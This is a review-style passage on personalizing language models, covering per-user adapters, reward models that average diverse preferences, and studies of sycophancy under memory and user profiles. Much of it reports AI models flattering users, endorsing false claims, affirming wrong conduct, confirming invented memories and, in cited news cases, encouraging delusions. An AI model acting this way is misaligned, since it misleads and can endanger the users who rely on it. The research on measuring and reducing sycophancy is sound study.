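A browsing history contains much more text than most people write, but it may reveal less about them. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) used the Google search histories of 150 people to collect the web pages they had visited. They trained one adapter per person for a model with 600 million weights, using DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

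The adapters learned something specific to each person. A person's adapter raised the probability of each token by an average of about 46% over the untuned model on that person's held-out pages, and by about 31% on other people's pages. Most of the improvement was therefore general, perhaps because everyone's pages were in German and came from the web.

The researchers then tried to predict how each person would answer 36 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Under their main scoring method, the untuned model's choice matched the person's answer 33.7% of the time and the adapted model's choice 32.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guessing would match 25%. The adapters made correct answers more likely, but made a person's answer less likely when it was wrong. Retrieving passages from the visited pages barely improved the predictions.

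One possible explanation is that people do not remember everything they read, so an adapter trained on the pages a person visited may contain knowledge that the person lacks. Records of a person's decisions, such as past ratings, are probably more useful for predicting their judgments than the pages they visited.

The person-specific effect on held-out pages tended to be larger for people with more text, but it did not grow in proportion to the amount of text. The researchers excluded people with extremely large or small collections, and they did not analyze whether people with unusual interests benefited more.

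### Storage and training time

Personal adapters need the most storage per user. The table gives the storage each method needs beyond the language model itself, assuming two bytes per number.

| Method | Shared by all users | For each user |
|---|---|---|
| Personal adapter | 13 MB | 8.4 MB |
| Learned vectors | 410 MB | 66 KB, plus 8.2 KB per past record |
| Profile-to-PEFT hypernetwork | 615 MB | Nothing, if it generates the adapter anew for each request |
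| LINEUP | 151 MB | 16 bytes |

Sui and colleagues calculate that 1,024 users would need a total of 8.6 GB with personal adapters and 151 MB with LINEUP. LINEUP takes less space once there are 17 users. The 16 bytes do not include the user's history or the short numerical summary of it that selects the factors.

Cao and colleagues emphasize that their learned vectors need about 130 times fewer trained numbers per user than a personal adapter, but their method also stores a vector for every past record. With 1,000 records per user, these stored vectors take up 8.2 MB, almost as much as a personal adapter.

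Training for one user takes little time on a server. On a news-headline task with 200 records, Cao and colleagues measured 76 seconds to train a personal adapter and 19 seconds to train the learned vectors, using one data-center graphics processor. For a million users, training the adapters would take about 880 days of processor time per update. Retrieval avoids this training but makes every prompt longer.

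Training on the user's own phone keeps the history private. Geyko and colleagues showed that an iPhone 17 Pro can train an adapter for a model with three billion weights. In tagging films, the adapters trained on the phone were about as accurate as those trained on a server (48.6% compared with 48.8%), and training on the phone took a median of three minutes.

Training on longer histories takes hours. Training on 405 product reviews took 1.7 hours and used 47% of the phone's battery charge. With 987 reviews, a full battery ran out a little over halfway through training, and a run on mains power took more than seven hours. The phone slowed to about half its initial speed as it heated up, and pausing to let it cool made the run longer overall. The app also had to stay open with the screen on, because it could not use the graphics processor in the background on iOS.

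Training time and energy are nearly proportional to the number of tokens, at about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules per token. If Ines's 200 articles average 500 tokens, three passes through them would take just under an hour and use about a fifth of a battery charge. That would be acceptable once a month, but not after every new article.

### Forgetting after personal tuning

Narrow training, such as training on one person's texts, is known to weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, especially when the developer does not mix in general text. Wigbels and colleagues anticipated this, so they scored their adapted models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the full answers rather than relying on the models to reply with a letter. In a check with simple questions, the adapted models chose the right answer 70% to 72% of the time when scored this way, but did no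 better than chance when they had to give a letter. The researchers do not report how well the untuned model did with letters, so the check does not show how much of this ability the training removed.

The LaMP comparisons cannot detect forgetting, because they test each adapter only on the task it was trained for. An adapter that writes good headlines about moss could have become worse at arithmetic without affecting its score. None of the five studies measured general abilities before and after personal tuning, and whether safety behavior survives tuning is a separate question. LoRA probably reduces the risk of forgetting, since Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that it changes a model's existing behavior less than full fine-tuning, though it also learns less.

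Forgetting is also reversible if the developer keeps the adapter separate from the original weights. Ines's assistant could use her adapter for headlines and switch it off for a question about her taxes. If a user's habit matters for every kind of request, as with someone who always needs short sentences, the adapter has to stay on, so the developer should test it on ordinary tasks as well as on the user's own texts.

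## Users whose preferences differ from the majority's

A record of someone's writing shows how that person writes, but not which answers they want from a chatbot. Developers usually learn this by showing people two answers to the same question and asking them to pick one. They train a reward model to predict these picks, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard method, one reward model covers everyone, so an answer gets the same score whether a particular user would like it or not.

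### How one reward model averages people's choices

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores to get the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities best fit the recorded choices. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if every person were undecided and picked A 70% of the time, so you can't tell from the scores that the population has two groups with opposite preferences.

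Training the chatbot then exaggerates the majority's preference. The developer rewards high-scoring answers but penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise between the two is

π_A / π_B = (p_A / p_B) · e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two answers before training and π_A and π_B the probabilities afterward. From an even start and with β = 0.1, the trained chatbot favors A by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The 30% who prefer B almost never get it. With no penalty at all, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out, the chatbot would disregard the minority completely.

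That paper proposes a different penalty, under which the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. In this example, setting β to 1 has the same effect. The chatbot gives B 30% of the time, but to random users. On average, users get their preferred answer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if everyone gets A. More varied answers help someone who asks repeatedly, but matching answers to people requires information about who is asking.

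Choices also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose these high-income students make up 80% of users and rate an answer 8 out of 10 if it mentions the grant and 9 if it does not, while low-income students rate the same answers 10 and 0. Mentioning the grant gives the higher average rating, 8.4 compared with 7.2, but 80% of users would choose the answer that omits it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses by dividing the best possible average by the average that the trained model achieves. If the trained model omits the grant, the result here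 is about 1.17.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also show that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each alternative. When Borda count is used as a voting rule, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

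A single set of scores may not describe the population's choices. Suppose half the users always rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other half choose at random. Then 75% of choices favor A over B, and the same share favor B over C and A over C. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies odds, so 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C imply 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C, and no set of scores can fit all three percentages. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model can explain every individual's choices and still fail to explain the population's.

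### Models that represent disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards.

They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. When the model trained on only one half, it attributed most of the variation in scores to the answers themselves (89% for one half and 77% for the other). This fell to 53% when it trained on both halves, so the method detected the conflict between the two criteria even though the model did not receive the criterion for each pair.

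The predicted range also helped with prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted range lowered this to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

For a minority user, this kind of caution could prevent answers that some people find very bad. But it cannot give answer B to the people who want it, because the predicted range is the same for every user. When the range is wide, a developer could have the chatbot ask the user what they prefer.

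### Inferring preferences from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model whose scores depend on the user. A new user first picks the better answer in each of a few pairs. An encoder network converts these choices into a list of numbers, z, which represents the user's preferences. The reward model then scores each answer given z, so the same weights can rank answer A first for one user and answer B first for another.

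In the main language experiment, simulated users preferred either the more helpful or the more honest answer. A reward model based on GPT-2 predicted their choices with 50% accuracy under the standard method and 75% with the encoder. With four types of user, the encoder raised accuracy from 53% to 61%.

The standard method scored 50% largely because of how the test was designed. The researchers focused on pairs of answers that divided the users, and when two equally common types of user want opposite things, no single ranking can satisfy more than half of them. The smaller gain with four types better indicates how hard the problem becomes as users get more varied.

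The encoder also outputs its uncertainty about z, which a developer can use to choose the most informative questions. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed for the same performance. But the encoder learns from other users which patterns of choices to expect, so, like the hypernetworks that generate adapters, it may work badly for someone whose preferences are unlike anyone else's.

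Developers with personal reward models do not need to train a separate chatbot for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a simple alternative in which a shared chatbot writes several answers and the user's personal reward model selects one.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) keeps one chatbot for everyone but changes its training goal. The algorithm sorts users into groups, using the same kind of clustering as Mansour and colleagues, and gives each group its own reward model. Then, at each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

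The researchers first used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. With equal numbers in each group, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is less accurate than guessing.

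They then compared trained chatbots with the untrained one on 50 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often the trained chatbot's answer won, averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten times as many users in group A | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Worst-off group | 56.6% | 57.2% |

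For group B, the worst-off method gained about 4 points over a single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups, which could be chance with so few questions. The apparent 12-point improvement may partly come from balanced training data, because the worst-off method also seems to have trained on equal numbers.

The method works best when one answer can satisfy both groups. In a smaller experiment, 80% of users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the chatbot learned to write short, positive reviews. When two answers are incompatible and both groups care equally, the best it can do for the worst-off group is to give each answer half the time. In the 70/30 example, the minority's chance of getting B would rise from almost nothing to 50%, but the share of all users who get their preferred answer would fall from 70% to 50%. The number of groups is also fixed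 in advance, so a user who fits none of them is assigned to the closest one.

### How much preferences vary

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known data on differences between real users. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. Many conversations were about values or controversial subjects, where the researchers expected disagreement.

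Participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown with three randomly chosen others.

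*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed what the same participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter of participants. Some people wanted a chatbot to seem human or to have strict safeguards, while others wanted the opposite. The percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted short answers, and two human coders agreed only moderately.

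Group membership explains some of the differences. One model ranked seven places lower among PRISM participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa, although rankings from small samples were noisy. In the US data, letting 100 white participants choose a model for everyone seemed to give a better average result than letting a representative 100 choose, but a worse result for non-white people.

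These comparisons do not show how much of the variation between individuals comes from their groups, but other studies suggest that the share is small. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to predict how individuals would judge texts. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), demographic information about the raters did not help that model. In a policy survey analyzed in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options only 3.7% to 7.6% of the time.

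A group model based on demographics would therefore miss much of what individuals want. Tests with simulated users could hide this, because simulated people are too alike. When GPT-6 Sol simulated the survey's respondents, two personas from the same demographic group chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time.

### Preferences that the data cannot show

People can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grieving user who would like a reply that draws on their faith. If every answer is secular, that user's choices cannot reveal this preference.

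In a survey, 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers written to reflect different values. Their preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models almost all leaned toward secular values and self-expression. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same question in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

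Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models each of four values, using questions from PRISM and an AI judge in place of human raters. Fine-tuning with PRISM's original answers hardly changed the models' behavior, but with more diverse answers, the tuned model expressed the intended value better than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Widening the range of answers on offer may therefore help outlier users more than collecting more choices between similar answers.

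### A test with real users

The experiments by Poddar and by Chakraborty and their colleagues used simulated people with simple, consistent preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization on 530 of the original PRISM participants, two years after they gave their ratings. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The personalized version had ten learned vectors for each participant, much like those Cao and colleagues used for writing tasks. The ratings range from 0 to 100.

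| Version | Chosen as best after one answer | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| User described in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Tuned on all participants' ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Tuned on all ratings, with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Tuning on everyone's ratings accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement, and personalization for the rest. Part of the improvement came from the tuned models writing longer answers, which people tended to choose. The personalized model still did better than the generic model after adjustment for length. The tuned models also flattered users more.

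The prompted version did worst, largely because its answers were the shortest. Answers had an average rating of 52 when the prompts gave only demographic facts, compared with 59 when they also summarized the person's stated preferences and past ratings. The researchers used small models and did not optimize the prompts, so prompting may work better with the best current models.

Personalization may still have much to offer outlier users, despite the small gain from personal vectors. The median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues found that the answers being compared were too similar to reveal some common preferences. The results are also averages over all participants, which can hide a large benefit for a few unusual people.

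Collecting more data from each person would be worthwhile if their preferences last. When the participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But better methods may also be necessary. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in whether they meet one user's needs, and leading models did badly.

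Simulated users are not an adequate substitute for real ones. In the PRISM-X study, GPT-4o received each participant's profile and four conversations, and it identified the participant's favorite version 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

### What users should be able to personalize

Few people would object to a user choosing blunt answers or bullet points, because the choice mainly affects that user. People disagree more about whether users should also be able to personalize factual claims, contested values or a chatbot's willingness to help with something harmful.

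One argument for wide personalization is autonomy. Adults choose their own newspapers, advisers and religious communities, and could choose their chatbots the same way. The argument also applies to how developers learn what people want. On average, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit ratings or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits.

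Pluralism is another argument for personalization. A model without personalization still has values, as the secular leaning of all 21 models shows. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the criticism that a single model imposes its developers' values on everyone else as if they were universal. On this view, refusing to personalize favors people who already share the default values.

The first argument for shared limits is that they protect other people. Someone who wants help harassing a neighbor also has an unusual preference, and a method that gives more weight to rare preferences cannot distinguish this person from the student who needs the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues add that users' preferences can conflict with their own interests when they are short-sighted or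 lack information.

A limit on personalizing facts still leaves users plenty of choice. Among the PRISM participants who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. A user can reasonably choose which of these to see first in an answer about a vaccine, but that preference has no bearing on how well the vaccine works.

Personalization is harder when values are contested. A Catholic who asks about assisted dying may find advice based on the Church's teaching more useful than a general survey of opinions. But a chatbot that always argues from a user's existing beliefs could narrow the range of views the person encounters. Many PRISM participants distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. Under that distinction, the chatbot would present several positions by default, but argue from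 one tradition when the user asks and make clear that it is doing so.

An earlier proposal by Kirk and others, "personalisation within bounds", would let users adapt a model as long as they do not violate certain community values or rules. It is hard to decide who should set those bounds. Safeguards were among the most disputed subjects in the PRISM answers, and settling them by majority choice would bring back the averaging problem, with higher stakes for minorities whose ordinary views offend the majority. Limits that prevent identifiable harm to others are easier to justify than limits that reflect what most people find distasteful.

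Enforcing such limits requires more than one score. A single reward model combines how much a user likes an answer's tone, believes its claims and approves of its morals, so personalizing that score personalizes all three. A developer could have the chatbot write several answers, discard those that fail shared checks for accuracy and harm, and use the personal reward model to rank the rest. This would give users control over style and emphasis without rewarding the chatbot for breaking the shared rules. It would help outlier users only if the chatbot produced at least one answer that suited them and the checks did not mistake unusual answers for harmful ones.

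## Whether personalization makes models more sycophantic

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user in ways that reduce accuracy or independent judgement. Personalization could increase it by giving a chatbot more of the user's beliefs and wishes to agree with, but it could also make the chatbot's criticism more precise. Results differ partly because researchers measure different kinds of sycophancy.

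### Four kinds of sycophancy

| Kind | Example | How information about the user could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | A user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and the chatbot recommends them | The model treats a stored belief as a fact |
| Affirming the user's conduct | A user skipped a friend's wedding without apologizing, and the chatbot sees nothing wrong with that | Details about the user's stress or good intentions supply excuses |
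| Mirroring the user's views | The chatbot explains tax policy to a conservative from a conservative angle | The model infers the user's politics and selects arguments to match |
| Confirming an invented memory | A user mentions a trip that never came up before, and the chatbot claims to remember it | Real memories of similar trips make the false one plausible |

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 400 questions based on long conversation histories. Some questions contained a false claim related to the user's interests. Others invited the model to take the user's side on a matter of values, or referred to events that had never come up. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with 100 for full resistance to sycophancy. The table compares models without memory to the same models with Mem0, a widely used system that extracts short notes from past conversations.

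| Model | Memory | False facts | Values | Invented memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mem0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 88.6 | 87.8 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mem0 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 92.4 | 94.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mem0 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 18.3 |

Memory made all three models more sycophantic on every kind of question. The increase is surprising for invented memories, because a memory system gives the model a record to check such claims against. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave more than twice as much attention to each token of retrieved memory as to each token of the user's question. This suggests that the memories distracted the models, although attention alone does not show what caused an answer. The researchers wrote the questions to invite agreement, so the scores do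 not measure how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

### Tests with real users' conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini. On average, each student asked 90 questions and produced a conversation of about 34,000 tokens.

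The researchers then gave five models ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person was at fault in any way. The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile, which was a model's summary of those conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

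| Model | No context | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The profiles contained only information already in the conversations, yet they had a much larger effect on three of the models. Unlike the conversations, the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information about the student.

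Other results suggest that the details about the user mattered little here. Randomly combined conversations that contained nothing about any student raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In the two models checked, sycophancy was not significantly related to how accurately the model could describe the student's personality. Llama's results are less reliable than the others because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' conversations that made the model produce nonsense.

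Mirroring, by contrast, depended on how well the model could infer a student's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average, but a very accurate inference raised the rating by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with no inference. Some of this mirroring may be harmless, since the ratings measured similarity to the student's views and not whether an explanation was misleading.

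### Advisers and debating partners

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personalization can also make models less accepting of what users say. They tested nine models on five datasets with invented users. Each user had a short profile of randomly chosen traits such as age, education and personality, and the prompt gave no instructions for using the profile. A judge model compared each personalized answer with a generic one. The table shows how often the personalized answer had more of each quality, so 50% means no effect.

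| Quality | Personal advice | Judging the user's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging or deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

When giving personal advice, the models were warmer but more often questioned how the user had described the problem. Kelley and Riedl interpret this as greater independence. For example, a model might tell an anxious person who asks about changing jobs that the anxiety is the real problem. But the researchers assigned the profile traits at random, so a challenge based on them is not necessarily good advice and could mean the model relies too much on the profile.

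Kelley and Riedl tested how models judge conduct using the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, but found no change in how models assigned blame. Several differences in method could explain this. Jain and colleagues used memory profiles of real people and instructed models to personalize, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave no such instruction. Jain and colleagues also counted answers that suggested no fault at all, while Kelley and Riedl asked which of two answers assigned more blame.

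In debates, a model first defended a position, and the user then agreed or disagreed. When the user disagreed, the answer written with a user profile was more open to the user's view than the answer written without one in 72.6% of comparisons. Longer prompts alone did not explain this in Qwen3 235B, the one model checked. Adding neutral text had no effect (50.0%), while adding basic demographic facts raised the figure to 83.5%.

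A further test measured whether Qwen3 would adopt a view, not just become more open to it. The model had to defend its position against ten rounds of objections. A user profile alone did not make it change sides significantly more often, but objections based on the user's supposed personal experience did. These objections also contained different arguments, which may have been more persuasive. On factual questions, personalization did not systematically increase sycophancy.

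Kelley and Riedl attribute the pattern to the model's role, arguing that a profile helps a model acting as an adviser diagnose problems but makes one acting as a social peer more likely to agree. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the role while keeping the question the same. They tested the two roles on different datasets, and they classified one set of questions about pursuing long-term goals as a peer setting, although it resembles advice. Their study therefore does not show that a developer can prevent sycophancy by calling a chatbot an adviser.

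### Tailoring to the user or a general shift

A profile could increase sycophancy in two ways. The model might use the specific facts in it, or the presence of any profile might make the model more agreeable. In the second case, removing a few sensitive facts from the profile would not help much.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of profiles and retrieved conversations on 13 models. The profiles listed facts such as age, profession, health, emotional state and preferences. Averaged over the models, the scores for resistance to sycophancy, from 0 to 100, were as follows:

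| Added to the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.9 |
| Retrieved conversations | 67.3 |
| Profile | 30.9 |
| Profile and retrieved conversations | 25.3 |

The profile had a much stronger effect than the conversations. Adding conversations to the profile lowered the score further for nine of the 13 models, with the largest drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 59.5 to 14.9. The scores partly measure how far an answer moved from a generic one toward the user's preferences, so they may also penalize some reasonable tailoring.

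To see whether particular profiles were responsible, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and repeated each with 20 different profiles. At least three-quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy on 57.8% of the questions, while a quarter or fewer did so on only 5.5%.

The models still responded to what the profiles contained. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. Both results make sense if a model tends to agree with whatever preference it is given. Almost any profile can then lead to sycophancy, and its content determines what the model agrees with.

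Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide a better test because they included profiles that belonged to someone other than the user. They wrote 3,298 messages, each in the voice of a particular invented person seeking agreement, and sent them to 14 models. They counted a model's agreement only when the claim called for correction or qualification. The table shows how each kind of context changed the rate of agreement compared with the message alone.

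| Context before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +6.97 |
| The person's profile, then 32,000 tokens of their conversations | +3.53 |
| The person's profile, then 32,000 tokens of science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| Personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| Science and mathematics only | −1.45 |

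A profile had to fit the person to have much effect. The effect of a matching profile was positive for all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. It was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from someone else, so some of the shift did not depend on fit.

The two studies seem to conflict over whether a profile causes sycophancy regardless of its content, but they measured different things. Wang and colleagues selected questions that had already led to sycophancy, some of which might have done so without a profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues subtracted the rate of sycophancy without a profile, so such cases did not count toward the effect.

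Personalization probably increases sycophancy both by tailoring responses to the user and by shifting the model's behavior in general, and the balance depends on the kind of sycophancy. An arbitrary profile is enough to make a model warmer, more hesitant and more open to objections. Mirroring someone's politics or endorsing their mistaken claims depends more on relevant information about that person. Affirming bad conduct is harder to classify, because in Jain and colleagues' study even irrelevant conversations increased it for some models.

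### What memory systems leave out

A memory system can cause sycophancy by omitting parts of a conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral dilemma. They later asked the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject, giving it either the full conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

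| Context for GPT-5.2 | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with the memory system Mem0. The main reason seems to be that memory systems keep the user's claims but often drop the assistant's corrections. Mem0 reduced each conversation about a moral dilemma to 47 tokens on average. Its rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's belief (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). Zep, another memory system, seems to retain more of what the assistant said, and criticism lowered its rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

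Bensal and colleagues found the large effect on moral dilemmas using dilemmas with a widely accepted answer, so they had good reason to call the other answer wrong. On contested questions, the same test would count legitimate differences in values as sycophancy.

Agents that update their own memories could spread a mistaken belief further. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that an agent that has rewritten a user's claim as guidance reuses it even on other subjects. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents ignore, limit, update or use stored memories when they should.

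*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figure, a median sycophancy rate of about 97% for 18 models with stored memories. The lowest rate was 59%, for GPT-5.2. But the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that trigger sycophancy, and a model failed if any of its three answers was sycophantic. The result shows that nearly all of these models had the weakness, but not how often users would encounter it.

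### Shared training and personal tuning

A model can become sycophantic without any information about the individual user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly flattering. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update changed the general model, so the incident is evidence about training on many users' feedback rather than adapting to one person.

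Such feedback does not always reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the part of users, and by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where real users voted. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to study diverse values. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

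There were exceptions when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Developers who train on people's choices should therefore check how those people respond to mistaken claims as well as how much they like agreement overall.

Automated judges can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used such judges to train copies of the three-billion-weight Llama 3.2. Models whose judges favored values such as supportiveness or social harmony agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge and 36.9% under judges that favored the opposite values. The researchers had selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

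That experiment changed the model's weights but did not adapt them to individual users. All seven studies in this section with results on profiles, conversations or memories put the information about the user in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. The closest evidence on personal tuning comes from PRISM-X, where the tuned models flattered users more, but most of that tuning was shared across users.

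It is therefore unclear whether a personal adapter makes a model more sycophantic, and the answer probably depends on the training data. An adapter trained on someone's headlines is unlikely to learn to agree with them, but one trained on their ratings could if they rate agreement highly. Someone who consistently prefers to be corrected might even get a less sycophantic model.

### Users with unusual or delusional beliefs

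Agreement can be dangerous for some people with rare beliefs. Jain and colleagues cite two cases reported by The New York Times in 2025. In one, a user became convinced during a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT that they had discovered a new mathematical formula and were a real-life superhero. In the other, ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that they could jump off a 19-story building and fly if they believed enough. These reports show how serious the harm can be, but not whether personalization contributed.

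None of the experiments described here tested people with delusions. Bensal and colleagues deliberately used plausible misconceptions, and the students in Jain and colleagues' study mostly discussed ordinary subjects. A model may reject a bizarre claim more readily than a plausible one, so the results could overstate the risk. They could also understate it, because someone with a delusion may return to the same belief for months.

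When given no user profile, the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from those who seemed open to it. This difference is about three times the average effect of a matching profile. People with fixed beliefs may often sound closed to disagreement, so they could get less correction even from a chatbot that has no profile of them.

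An unusual claim can also be true. A person with a rare disease may know facts about it that the chatbot lacks, and a model that discounts everything the user has said would lose this information. On Bensal and colleagues' science questions, correct beliefs stored in memory fixed about 40% of the answers the model had got wrong.

### Reducing sycophancy while keeping useful memories

Several groups have tested ways to reduce sycophancy without retraining the model. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and also measured how well the model could still answer questions about long conversations.

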